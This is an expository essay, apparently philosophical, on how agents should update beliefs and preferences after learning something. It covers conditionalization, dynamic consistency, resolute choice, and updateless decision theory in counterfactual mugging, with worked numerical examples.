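Under *inertial updating*, the subject of the 2023 paper by Dominiak and colleagues, an agent adopts the distribution closest to her prior among those compatible with her evidence. Each agent has her own measure of distance, and some measures lead to ordinary conditionalization whenever E has positive probability. But the agent can also measure the distance to distributions she had considered impossible, so she always has a belief to adopt.

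Her prior does not determine what that belief will be. Suppose a second agent also gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, but uses ordinary Euclidean distance. The two agents would accept exactly the same bets on the coin until they learn that it landed on neither face. The second agent then gives each of the other four possibilities a probability of 1/4, so she thinks there is an even chance that the coin landed on a marked spot, while the agent with the list thinks this is impossible.

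Dynamic consistency, which normally ensures that an agent conditionalizes, does not apply after a null event. Dominiak and colleagues call this a major drawback of the standard model. Their theory relies instead on a condition from Pietro Ortoleva that also applies after null events. It requires, for example, that an agent have the same preferences after learning A as after learning B if learning either would make her certain of the other. They show that inertial updating predicts exactly the same behaviour as Ortoleva's theory, in which an agent who observes something sufficiently unlikely rejects her prior and chooses a new one.

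*Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) deals with a different sort of surprise, in which an agent receives a kind of information she had no plan for. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 50% chance of no improvement, 30% of partial improvement and 20% of complete improvement. A computer system then reports that 80% of similar patients improved. The report rules nothing out, and the doctor may not know how likely the system was to produce it. If the doctor uses one of the Bayesian measures of distance, she changes her probabilities to 20%, 48% and 32%, which keeps the ratio between partial and complete improvement. This version of the theory assumes that every state has positive prior probability, so it does not cover evidence that the agent had considered impossible.

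*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives an agent a conditional probability system over causal models, which describe how some variables affect others. In one example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He is certain of a model in which the bounty eliminates the snakes, and expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start breeding cobras to collect the bounty, some escape, and his utility is −5. His model cannot explain this, so he adopts one that includes the breeding, and he withdraws the bounty.

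After an observation, the updated system covers only models that could have produced it. Suppose the governor learns that his officials miscounted and there are no cobras left. His updated system contains no probabilities, even conditional ones, for his original model, because that model could not have produced the first count. To reconsider it, he would have to go back to the system he had before the count, which he can do only if, like the scientist, he has kept it.

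### What the agent has stored and what an observer can see

Whether preferences can be undefined depends on what a preference is. Some economists use the word only for how an agent chooses or is disposed to choose. Preferences are then automatically complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and an agent may not have made a judgement about every pair of options.

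If the scientist stored only her conditionalized probabilities, "undefined" describes her internal state, because nothing she has stored gives a probability for the hypothesis given blue. If she also kept her prior, that probability can be calculated, but an observer who sees her act only while she believes the outcome was red cannot know this. For the observer, "undefined" means only that her choices so far do not show whether she has such a probability.

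Her response to the correction is evidence of what she had stored, though not proof. Halpern and colleagues interpret an agent's beliefs after events of probability zero as an analyst's model of how the agent will behave, not as beliefs the agent consciously holds beforehand. So the scientist might form a new opinion on the spot. But if she gives the hypothesis a probability of exactly 0.2, she probably kept her prior, since her conditionalized probabilities were compatible with any answer. Even then, "she kept her prior" may not mean that she stored it, because some philosophers, as Meacham points out, count any function as an ur-prior if it correctly links an agent's evidence to her credences over time.

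The scientist who kept her preferences would cancel the study if she learned of the mistake, while the scientist who stopped caring about the blue worlds would have no reason to. If what she would do counts toward what she cares about, the first scientist still cares about those worlds, even if her assistant never confesses. This is a reply to someone who might object that to stop acting on a possibility is to stop caring about it. Nesov's remark about functional indistinguishability suggests something similar to that objection.

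Halpern and colleagues describe an imaginary tribe whose members pray every morning because they are certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. They are disposed to change their minds if they see it rise without a prayer, but this never happens because they never skip a morning.

The objector could reply that only actions taken while the evidence stands should count. But by that standard, a woman who knows that her friend's plane has landed no longer cares whether her friend dies in a crash.

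The objection is stronger if Anna can never come to doubt her evidence. Suppose this evidence is only that the informant said "even". If she also considers only worlds in E when she chooses, her preferences about the other worlds will never affect what she does, so we can predict her choices just as well by saying that she doesn't care about those worlds. Whether she kept her preferences or became indifferent would matter only if somebody changed how she makes decisions. If she began to choose policies by her prior, she would refuse Omega's penny if she had kept her preferences, and accept it if she had become indifferent.

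## When updating carries out the earlier plan

Suppose Anna has to leave her stall before the weather forecast arrives, so she writes instructions for an assistant who will hear it and place the order. She writes "ice cream if dry, umbrellas if rain", because that policy has the highest expected profit, $71. The assistant hears "dry" and orders ice cream. If Anna had stayed, heard the forecast and conditionalized on it, she would have placed the same order, doing only what she already wanted done if the forecast was dry.

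The strongest reason not to call an update a change of preference is that it carries out the earlier plan. People whose preferences change may want to stop their later selves from acting on the new ones. Parfit's young Russian nobleman, who expects to become a rightist, would stop his older self from giving money to the right if he could. Anna, by contrast, has no reason to restrict her later choices. She would even pay up to $12 to hear the forecast, because hearing it raises the most she can expect from $59 to $71.

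### Three conditions on preferences

Let f, g and h be options, each of which gives some outcome in every world. Let fEh be the option that gives the outcomes of f in worlds in E and the outcomes of h everywhere else. We can then state dynamic consistency and consequentialism more exactly than before, and add a third condition:

- *Dynamic consistency*: after learning E, the agent prefers f to g exactly when she preferred fEh to gEh beforehand.
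- *Consequentialism*: her preference between f and g after learning E depends only on their outcomes in E, so h makes no difference to it.
- The *sure-thing principle*, Savage's second postulate: if she prefers fEh to gEh for one h, she does so for every h.

The sure-thing principle concerns preferences at a single time, but it follows from the two conditions on learning, dynamic consistency and consequentialism. If Anna prefers fEh to gEh, dynamic consistency requires her to prefer f to g after learning E. Consequentialism requires that this preference not depend on what she would have received if E were false. Dynamic consistency then requires her to prefer fEh′ to gEh′ for any other option h′.

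An agent that maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes satisfies all three. The options fEh and gEh have the same outcomes outside E, so those outcomes cancel when we subtract one expected utility from the other:

EU(fEh) − EU(gEh) = the sum, over all worlds w in E, of P(w) × [U(f, w) − U(g, w)]

= P(E) × [EU(f | E) − EU(g | E)].

Since P(E) is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so dynamic consistency holds. The right-hand side does not depend on h or anything else outside E, so consequentialism and the sure-thing principle also hold.

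However, if Anna kept her prior but stopped caring about rainy days, she would also order ice cream and satisfy dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency compares rankings of options, so we can't use it to tell whether her probabilities or her utilities changed. It does show that if we call the update a change of preference, it is a change her earlier self would have wanted.

### From consistency back to Bayes' rule

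The proof also works in reverse. Suppose Anna maximizes expected utility both before and after the forecast, with the same utilities, but on hearing "dry" she gives sun a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.4. She is offered a ticket that costs 35 cents and pays $1 if it is sunny, with a refund if the forecast is not "dry". Before the forecast, the ticket is worth 0.2 × 65 − 0.3 × 35 = 2.5 cents to her after subtracting its price, so she wants to hold it. After hearing "dry", she values it at 0.3 × 65 − 0.7 × 35 = −5 cents and wants to get rid of it. For any probability other than 0.4, there is a price at which she would change her mind.

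Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give the general proof in a few lines. Dynamic consistency requires the agent's ranking after E to match the ranking given by conditionalized probabilities. With the utility function fixed, only one set of probabilities fits that ranking, so her updated probabilities must be the conditionalized ones. Noor and Yang credit Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, with the earliest formal version of this folk wisdom. Ghirardato assumed less, deriving both expected utility and Bayesian updating from axioms about preferences.

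In 1993, Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton dropped the sure-thing principle but kept Savage's other axioms, both before and after learning. They required the agent to compare f and g after E by comparing fEh and gEh, where h is the option she had originally chosen. They showed that such an agent must still have a single set of probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. But as Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) point out in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, she need only be "probabilistically sophisticated", meaning that she judges an option by how likely it makes each outcome. She might, for example, give extra weight to the worst outcome and so fail to maximize expected utility. Epstein and Le Breton's version of consistency allows this because it lets her preferences after E depend on h.

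These theorems show how an agent's beliefs must change if her desires stay the same, but not that she should keep her desires the same. Siniscalchi (2011) notes that Bayesian updating ensures dynamic consistency only if the agent's risk preferences do not change. The converse results likewise assume the same utility function before and after learning. Without that assumption, an agent who keeps her prior and puts the evidence into her utilities, as Vassend described, is also dynamically consistent.

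They also leave the agent free to decide how much to trust her sources. Suppose a forecaster claims to say "dry" before 80% of dry days and 20% of rainy ones. Anna thinks it equally likely that the claim is true and that the forecaster says "dry" every day. She therefore gives a "dry" report probability 0.9 before a dry day and 0.6 before a rainy one, so hearing it raises her probability of a dry day from 0.5 to 0.6. She has conditionalized on the report using her own view of the forecaster. Somebody who took the forecaster's claim at face value would expect 0.8, and might wrongly conclude that Anna does not follow Bayes' rule or that she has come to care less about dry days.

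Noor and Yang found a way to detect this kind of distrust. If the forecaster instead claimed to say "dry" before only 8% of dry days and 2% of rainy ones, the ratio would still be 4 to 1, and an agent who fully trusted the claim would again move to 0.8. Anna would move only to about 0.51, because she would attribute such an improbable report to a forecaster who always says "dry".

A distribution can also look like the result of conditionalizing without describing anybody's beliefs. Statisticians sometimes start from a baseline distribution over possible models or actions and reduce the weight of each according to its loss on the data. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) take Bayesian conditioning to be the only dynamically consistent way to update beliefs. The loss-based methods amount to conditioning only if the loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood,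 up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise, McAlinn and Takanashi interpret the resulting distribution as a randomized rule for choosing.

### The best plan by the prior

A common defence of conditionalization is that it is the agent's best plan for updating, judged by her prior. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, traces this argument to Savage, I. J. Good and Peter Brown. In the argument, the agent learns something, then faces a decision and chooses the option with the highest expected utility by her new credences.

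In Pettigrew's example, a meteorologist named Condi knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. Her credences are 60% for Panama City, 20% for Pensacola, 15% for Mobile and 5% for Biloxi. The first two are in Florida, and a friend is about to tell her whether the hurricane hit Florida. If the answer is yes, conditionalizing would raise her credence in Panama City to 75%. Suppose she plans to move to 70% instead, and will then be offered a ticket for 72 cents that pays $1 if the hurricane hit Panama City. By her prior credences, a plan to conditionalize is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 cents, because she would buy the ticket if she heard "Florida". Her own plan is worth nothing, because she would refuse the ticket.

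As in the earlier two-urn problem, conditionalizing leads to the best choice after each piece of evidence, so no other plan can do better on average. Any plan that departs from conditionalization after evidence with positive probability does worse in some decision problem.

This argument assumes that:

- the agent will learn exactly one of a set of propositions, which between them cover every possibility and exclude one another;
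- she will learn it with certainty, and already has a credence in it;
- her plan specifies a single response to each piece of evidence.

Pettigrew is most interested in the requirement that a plan permit only one response to each piece of evidence. Suppose Condi's plan permits her to move to either 70% or 80% on hearing "Florida", with a similar choice between Mobile and Biloxi if the answer is no. Lewis's argument from losing series of bets does not rule out this plan, because her prior is an average of the credences it permits. Pettigrew's argument does rule it out if we value a plan at the average of what its permitted responses would earn. Condi would buy the 72-cent ticket under only one of the two responses, so her plan is worth only 1.2 cents. But we could instead include in her prior credences about which response she will have. If she thinks she is more likely to move to 80% when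 the hurricane did hit Panama City, her response is further evidence, and the plan is acceptable.

This conclusion is about plans, and further premises are needed to show what an agent should believe once she has the evidence. The usual argument assumes that she always knows in advance what she might learn, that she is required to make a plan, and that she is required to follow it. Philosophers have denied each of these assumptions, and Pettigrew himself has denied the last. If Condi has already moved to 70%, she should refuse the ticket given her new credences, and only by the standard of her prior should she have planned otherwise.

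The argument uses the prior to evaluate plans, as an updateless agent does. It supports conditionalizing only in problems where no predictor reacts to the agent's policy.

### When events cannot be judged separately

The outcomes outside E cancelled in the proof because expected utility is a sum with a separate term for each world. Many people's preferences do not have this form. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) gives the example of a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. She announces that Abigail will get the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails. The coin lands heads, and Benjamin asks her to toss again, because she said she preferred tossing a coin to giving the treat to Abigail.

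If the mother considers only what can still happen, Benjamin is right, because she has one treat, two children and a coin, as before. But if she tosses again, the loser can repeat the argument, and nobody ever gets the treat. To refuse, she has to say that Benjamin already had his chance, which means counting what would have happened on tails.

| On heads | Abigail's overall chance if Benjamin gets the treat on tails | Abigail's overall chance if Abigail gets the treat on tails |
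|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abigail | 1/2 | 1 |
| Toss again | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Give it to Benjamin | 0 | 1/2 |

The mother wants the chances to be as equal as possible. If Benjamin would have received the treat on tails, then on heads it is best to give it to Abigail and second best to toss again. If Abigail would have received it on tails, the order is reversed. This violates the sure-thing principle, because her ranking of what happens on heads depends on what happens on tails. If she is dynamically consistent, she must also violate consequentialism.

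The example shows how unclear it can be whether preferences have changed. A mother who tosses again still prefers tossing to giving Abigail the treat, as she did at the start, but she abandons her plan. A mother who gives Abigail the treat carries out her plan, but she now prefers giving it to Abigail to tossing again. This second mother's preferences about the remaining options have changed, but her preferences about whole plans have not.

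Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss a similar case from Peter Diamond. They suggest that people may reasonably value a half chance of a good at more than half the value of the good, which would explain why giving each child a half chance seems better than giving one of them the treat outright. We could also describe the outcomes in more detail, so that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her". The mother could then look only at the outcomes on heads and still refuse to toss again, but the description of those outcomes would have to include the chance that Benjamin had on tails. Bradley and Stefánsson do not decide between this approach and giving up the dominance condition that the mother violates.

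### Hammond's argument

In the 1980s the economist Peter Hammond used consequentialism and consistency to argue for expected utility itself. He required that an agent behave at any point in a decision tree as she would if the tree had started there, and that the consequences of her behaviour, not the shape of the tree, explain everything she does. Her ranking of two options must then stay the same if we mix each with the same chance of the same third outcome, by the reasoning we used for the sure-thing principle. This condition is the *independence axiom*, and with a continuity assumption it leads to expected utility.

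Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of regret. He illustrates the relevant kind of regret with a story of Savage's, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to pay $2,228.41 for one with a radio, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car he would not pay $93.85 for a radio. If he buys it, he will regret a mistake that he could have foreseen, which is different from regretting bad luck. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid such regret in every finite decision tree if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive, satisfy independence and satisfy a strict form of the sure-thing principle. (He excludes events of probability zero.)

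The mother can accept Hammond's mathematics but reject his premise that she should evaluate the rest of a decision tree as she would a new tree starting at that point. In the new tree, Benjamin would not yet have had his chance. Hammond's argument shows that she cannot keep her attitude to fairness and meet both of his requirements, but it would take a separate argument to show that she should give up fairness rather than one of the requirements.

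Bradley and Stefánsson describe three ways for such an agent to behave. A *myopic* agent does whatever seems best at each moment, so she plans to give Abigail the treat on heads but then tosses again. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and takes her later choices as fixed when she plans, so she might ask a neighbour to toss the coin and hand over the treat. A *resolute* agent adopts the best plan and keeps to it. Bradley and Stefánsson report that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophistication.

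### The branch that did not happen

Resolute agents have a further problem, because it is not always clear what would have happened outside E. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, gives an example in which E has a probability of one half and the agent has a choice to make whether or not it occurs. If E occurs, she can choose:

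- X, a 50% chance of $112;
- Y, a 50% chance of $100;
- Z, $40 for certain.

If E does not occur, she can choose A, a 50% chance of $100, or B, $40 for certain.

She values these plans by *rank-dependent utility*, a theory in which people give too little weight to moderate and high chances and so place a premium on certainty. With the typical figures that Wakker uses, a 50% chance of the best prize receives a weight of about 0.42, and a certain prize receives a weight of 1. Her values for the six plans are:

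| | A if E does not occur | B if E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| X if E occurs | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| Y if E occurs | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Z if E occurs | 23.9 | 25.7 |

Her best plan is X with A. To find out how she ranks Y and Z after E occurs, we ask which she would choose if X were not available. According to Wakker, everyone who had written about updating for resolute agents used *committed updating*, which keeps the choice outside E fixed at A because A was part of the best plan. Y with A is worth 24.2 and Z with A is worth 23.9, so she ranks Y above Z. Wakker proposes *strategic updating*, which pairs each option with the choice outside E that would have gone best with it. That is A for Y, worth 24.2, and B for Z, worth 25.7, so she ranks Z above Y.

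Wakker argues that the agent had a reason to choose A only because X was available. If X had never been available, her best plan would have been to choose Z with B. Committed updating removes X from her options but keeps the choice of A that depended on it. If some other option had made B part of the best plan, committed updating would have ranked Z above Y. The ranking of Y and Z therefore depends on a third option that she can no longer have.

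Wakker allows that committed updating is sometimes right. If the agent expected X to be available and discovers only after E that it isn't, she would have chosen A, and she should take Y. Machina's mother had announced her plan to both children, so what she would have done on tails was also fixed. But he thinks these agents rank the options as they do because of misinformation or a prior commitment, not their attitude to risk.

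The example also shows why such an agent's later preferences have to refer to events that did not occur. Z with B is the only plan that guarantees her $40, and she values it highly because of that guarantee, which depends on the outcomes both in E and outside it. Once E has occurred, Z gives her $40 for certain whatever she would have done if E had not occurred, so she cannot tell from the outcomes in E alone whether she is completing a guaranteed plan. An agent that maximizes expected utility does not need to consider the events that did not occur, because she can add up the contributions from E and from elsewhere separately.

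This may make strategic updating look too easy. After E has occurred, the agent can justify choosing Z by saying that she would have chosen B, and she will never have to choose B. Wakker acknowledges that readers may find such "vacuous promises" unsatisfactory. But he proves that strategic updating always leads to the choices a resolute agent would make, so he replies that these readers should question resolute choice itself. He is willing for them to treat his result as a criticism of resolute choice.

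### Updating several priors at once

Hanany and Klibanoff apply a resolute approach to agents who do not have a single prior. In a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem, 40 of 120 balls are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose the agent thinks anywhere from 30 to 50 balls could be red, and judges each bet by its worst case. A bet that pays $1 on black is then worth 40/120, and one that pays $1 on red is worth 30/120, so she prefers the bet on black. If both bets also pay on yellow, the first is worth 70/120 and the second is worth 80/120, so she prefers the bet on red.

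Now suppose she will learn whether the ball is yellow before she chooses. If it isn't yellow, the probability of black is between 4/9 and 4/7, depending on the number of red balls, and the probability of red is between 3/7 and 5/9. If she conditionalizes every prior and again judges each bet by its worst case, she prefers black, because its lowest probability is 4/9 and red's is 3/7. This matches her original plan if yellow pays nothing. If yellow pays $1, she had planned to bet on red and now switches to black.

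The switch gives her a reason to avoid information. In the version where yellow pays, she values betting on red without learning anything at 80/120. If she learns whether the ball is yellow, she will end up with a bet on black or yellow, which she values beforehand at only 70/120. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, proves that for a wide class of preferences, information always has positive value if and only if the agent satisfies one direction of dynamic consistency. This direction requires that whenever she prefers f to g after learning E, she also preferred fEh to gEh beforehand.

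Hanany and Klibanoff's solution is to conditionalize only some of the priors. If yellow pays nothing, the agent can keep the priors with 30 to 40 red balls. Black then has a probability of at least 1/2, so she bets on it, as planned. If yellow pays $1, she can keep the priors with 40 to 50 red balls and bet on red. She learns in both cases that the ball is not yellow, but the probabilities she uses afterwards depend on what a yellow ball would have paid.

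She cannot avoid this in general by always keeping only the prior with 40 balls of each colour, which makes black and red equally likely. Suppose she can also choose a hedge that pays 19/36 of a dollar whether the ball is black or red, and pays the same as the other bets on yellow. Her original plans stay the same, but with equal probabilities she would now switch to the hedge, because 19/36 is more than 1/2. To keep to her plans, she must make the probability of black at least 19/36 in one problem and at most 17/36 in the other, which no single set of probabilities can do.

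Hanany and Klibanoff prove that, for agents who maximize expected utility, Bayes' rule is the only dynamically consistent rule that does not depend on which options were available. For agents who have several priors and judge options by the worst case, every dynamically consistent rule depends on the available options. This holds even though dynamic consistency here requires only that the agent's chosen plan remain best among the available options that match its outcomes outside E. If it also required her to keep her ranking of the options she rejected, no rule of the kind they study would meet it for all such agents.

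In this setting, what an agent believes after learning E depends on what she had planned to do. Anna can use her conditionalized probabilities for any decision she might face next, but Hanany and Klibanoff's agent uses probabilities tailored to one plan. Someone who wanted that agent's opinion about the urn for another purpose could not simply adopt them.

### Remembering everything that might have happened

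The usual objection to resolute choice is that nobody could carry it out in full. An agent would have to consider every risk she has ever run, including those that came to nothing, before making even a minor decision such as what to have for lunch. If she maximizes expected utility, however, she can forget what might have happened and keep only her conditionalized probabilities. Wakker accepts that resolute choice has this drawback. Machina replied that a complete analysis would include all those events, but that in practice people can ignore ones from long ago if their effects have faded.

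A result by Kim Border and Uzi Segal suggested that the problem might disappear by itself. Under a prior the agent held long ago, her present situation was extremely improbable, so nothing she does now can change her overall distribution of outcomes by much. Over such small changes, a smooth measure of value is almost linear in the probabilities, as expected utility is. If what she would have done in other situations is held fixed, her present preferences should therefore approach expected utility as time passes.

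Wakker shows that this need not happen if the choice elsewhere is not fixed. Suppose an agent has two equally good best plans: X here with A elsewhere, and Z here with B elsewhere. Y is an even chance of X or Z, plus a dollar either way. An agent who maximized expected utility and was indifferent between X and Z would prefer Y because of the dollar. A strategic updater can prefer both X and Z to Y, however improbable her present situation was. This is because X works best with A and Z works best with B, but neither A nor B works well with a mixture of X and Z.

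## What each reading tells the agent to do in counterfactual mugging

Machina's mother and Wakker's resolute agent took account of ruled-out worlds because they did not value each world separately and add up the results. Counterfactual mugging raises the question of whether an agent who does add up values this way should also take account of ruled-out worlds. Suppose Anna, who values every additional dollar equally, has seen the coin land tails and must decide whether to pay Omega $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it had predicted that she would pay on tails.

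If seeing tails changed her *probabilities*, she now assigns heads probability zero. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so she refuses.

If her *utilities* changed, heads still has probability 1/2, but every outcome under heads has the same utility, k. Paying has an expected utility of −50 + 0.5k and refusing has an expected utility of 0.5k, so she refuses again.

If her preferences about heads became *undefined* and she ranks options only by what they give her on tails, she also refuses. If she instead compares what the options give her on both heads and tails, paying is better under some ways of valuing heads and worse under others. She then has no preference between paying and refusing, so she isn't required to pay.

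Finally, she may have *kept her prior* and her utilities. This isn't enough to make her pay either, because she may still add up expected utility only over the worlds in E. She will pay only if she also gives the heads world its full weight when she chooses and accepts a theory on which her choice now settles what Omega predicts on heads.

The second requirement matters because *causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it causes, and paying after tails causes nothing in a world where the coin landed heads. Let q be the chance that Omega, on heads, predicts payment. If heads has its full weight, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000q. If Anna follows causal decision theory, she treats q as the same in both cases, so she refuses, however much she cares about the heads world. Paying is better only if q is 1 when she pays and 0 when she refuses.

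| Gain from paying, by the prior | Her choice settles the prediction | Her choice leaves the prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Heads has full weight | $4,950 | −$50 |
| Heads has no weight | −$50 | −$50 |

*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by how well the agent should expect things to go given that she takes it. If Anna follows this theory, she treats her payment as evidence about what Omega would predict, so she meets the second requirement. But if she has updated on tails, she gives heads no weight, so she also refuses to pay.

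An updateless agent meets both requirements because it uses its prior to choose a whole policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this "policy selection" and notes that the best policy is usually to condition on the observation. The paper gives an exception in which a blackmailer releases a computer virus only after predicting that the victim will pay to stop it. If stopping the virus costs $1,000 and leaving it alone costs $5,000, an agent that has updated on finding the virus will pay. An updateless agent never receives the threat, because its policy is to refuse and the blackmailer predicts this.

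Here the agent's choice affects whether it observes E, whereas in counterfactual mugging the choice affects outcomes outside E. An agent that is indifferent among all worlds without the virus may therefore choose differently from the updated agent, as in Fallenstein's examples. If the indifferent agent compares policies, it refuses whenever the constant k is above −1,000.

Problems like these do not need a supernatural predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one. On average she loses 50 cents per game if she shows low cards and 25 cents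 if she never shows any. To get the lower average, she has to give up 25 cents when she holds a low card, for the sake of a world in which she drew a high one. Demski and Garrabrant treat the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, though Bob only has to be good at reasoning about Alice.

### Binding a later self

Suppose Anna hears about Omega's game the day before the toss. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 to her, but she expects that if the coin lands tails, she will update and refuse. She would therefore spend up to $4,950 on a device that forced her to pay.

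Suppose that Anna's nephew Carl will play in her place. He has her prior, but once he sees tails he will not care what happens on heads. Anna would spend the same $4,950 to bind him. From her point of view, Carl's indifference would harm her plan as much as her own update would, and the same device would prevent either problem.

Martín Soto, a researcher who has worked with Demski on updateless decision theory, writes that before the toss an agent cares about what happens in both worlds, and afterwards it cares about only one. He considers this "not so different from our utility function changing", which we already know makes an agent work against its earlier plans.

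At her stall, Anna had no reason to restrict her later choices. In Omega's game, she has the same kind of reason to do so as Parfit's nobleman. But the nobleman has a reason to bind his older self even in ordinary circumstances, because his younger and older selves want different things. Anna needs to bind herself only in problems where her choice affects what she observes or what happens outside E.

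A sophisticated agent would foresee its refusal, so it would not plan to pay. A reader of Soto's post pointed out that such an agent is consistent in one sense, because it never abandons a plan. Wei Dai replied that the agent would still turn itself into one that pays if it could do so before hearing how the coin landed. Philosophers call a decision theory *self-recommending* if an agent using it to choose a decision theory would be permitted to choose that same theory. An updated agent's theory fails this test if the agent expects to meet Omega and can choose a theory before hearing how the coin landed. Garrabrant thinks that AI systems able to inspect and modify themselves might become updateless for this sort of reason.

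This argument supports binding oneself in advance. In Nesov's version of the problem, Anna hears of the game only after the toss, so she had no chance to bind herself. To conclude that she should pay, we must also assume that an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act. Defenders of updating reject that assumption.

The argument may not make a causal agent fully updateless. If Omega bases its prediction on a brain scan from last year, nothing Anna does today can cause a different prediction. A causal Anna would therefore see no benefit in committing to pay now, even before the toss, whereas an updateless Anna would pay.

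### What to let one's actions depend on

Soto argues that updatelessness has a drawback. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi and asks for money if the digit is odd. Anna does not know the digit, so she gives odd and even a probability of one half each and wants to be someone who pays. If she works out that the digit is odd and updates on it, she will refuse. But knowing the digit might help her elsewhere, for example if a quiz host asks for it. Soto concludes that the benefits of learning trade off against the strategic benefits of not updating.

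Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped develop this family of decision theories, replied that an updateless agent needs to stay ignorant only if somebody would punish it for knowing something. On his view, learning is just reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted. Anna can work out the digit, give the quiz host the right answer and still pay Omega. By her prior, this policy is better than avoiding the calculation.

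Soto agreed and restated the trade-off. An updateless agent may learn whatever it likes, but it has to use its prior to decide which of its actions should depend on what it learns, and that prior may be badly mistaken.

The game of chicken shows how this can go wrong. Two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, each loses 10. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 2. Anna could wait to see whether her rival has committed to driving straight, and swerve if so. But a rival who expects this will commit, and she will lose 1. Alternatively, she could drive straight whatever she sees. If p is her prior probability that this would make her rival give way, the policy is worth

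2p − 10(1 − p),

which is better than −1 if p is above 0.75. If both drivers begin with that much confidence, both adopt the policy and they crash. Each could see in time that the other had not given way. An updated driver would swerve at that point, but an updateless one is still acting on a prior in which the rival probably gives way.

Yudkowsky is right that an updateless agent can use information safely by the standard of its prior, but Soto's examples concern how good that standard is. Soto doubts that any rule for what to update on could be independent of the agent's beliefs, so he also doubts that superintelligent AI systems would all settle on the same degree of updatelessness. *Embedded Agency* adds the more basic limitation that the updateless theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every situation it might face.

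### Caring less about the other world

An agent need not give the heads world either full weight or none. When Dai suggested to Fallenstein that an agent might care less about such worlds without being indifferent to them, he used a version of counterfactual mugging with a much smaller prize. Let λ be the weight Anna gives to a dollar on heads, compared with a dollar on tails. If her choice settles the prediction, she pays whenever

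λ × prize > price.

For a prize of $10,000 and a price of $100, she pays if λ is above 0.01. In Dai's version the prize is $101, so she pays only if λ is above 100/101, or about 0.99.

An updateless agent has a λ of 1 and pays in both versions, while an agent that is indifferent to ruled-out worlds has a λ of 0 and refuses in both. An agent whose λ is between the two thresholds pays in the original problem and refuses in Dai's. Paying in the original problem is therefore poor evidence that an agent is updateless, since an agent with only slight concern for the other world also pays. The threshold in the original problem is higher if Omega is less accurate. If Omega predicts correctly 60% of the time, paying raises the chance of a favourable prediction by 20 percentage points, so an agent pays only if its λ is above 0.05.

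Partial caring is also hard to distinguish from doubt. Suppose Anna cares equally about both worlds but thinks there is a chance h that she misread the coin and it landed heads. If her choice determines the prediction, she pays when h × prize is greater than (1 − h) × price. This is the same rule as for partial caring, with λ = h / (1 − h), so a λ of one half corresponds to a one-in-three chance of heads.

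An agent with an intermediate λ still has a reason to bind itself, though in fewer cases. Suppose Anna's λ is 0.5 and Omega charges $6,000 for the chance of $10,000. After tails, she weighs $6,000 against $5,000 and refuses. Before the toss, she gave both worlds equal weight, so paying was worth $2,000 to her. Her earlier and later selves disagree at any price between $5,000 and $10,000, whereas with a λ of zero they would disagree at any price up to $10,000.

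Dai also suggested splitting the utility function into a part concerned with other people, which would stay updateless, and a part concerned with oneself, which would change with each observation. Anna might then pay Omega if the $10,000 would have gone to famine relief, but refuse if it would have gone to her. He took the idea seriously because he saw a problem in reconciling full updatelessness with selfish values.

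### Does an updateless agent need expected utility?

So far Anna has chosen her policy by its expected utility. Garrabrant questions whether an updateless agent has any reason to do this. In 2022 he wrote that, as far as he knew, every argument for expected utility assumes that when agents observe something, they stop caring about the worlds where they would have observed something else. He concluded that the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to abandon utility theory.

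*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post, connects this claim with Hammond's derivation of the independence axiom from consequentialism and dynamic consistency. An updateless agent gives up consequentialism, so it can violate independence and still follow its plans. This means an adversary cannot take its money by charging it once to adopt a plan and again to abandon it.

A reader of Garrabrant's comment tried to show that anyone who pays Omega must violate the independence axiom. Let N be keeping your money, P be handing over $50, and M be a $1 million prize that you receive only if you would have handed over the $50. N is better than P, but an even chance of P or M is better than an even chance of N or M. Mixing in M therefore seems to reverse the preference, violating the axiom.

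However, M is worth $1 million if you would pay and nothing if you would not, so it is a different outcome in each mixture. The choice is between a gamble, with a 50% chance each of losing $50 or gaining $1 million, and getting nothing for certain. Independence does not determine how to rank these options. An updateless agent that maximizes expected dollars satisfies independence and will pay.

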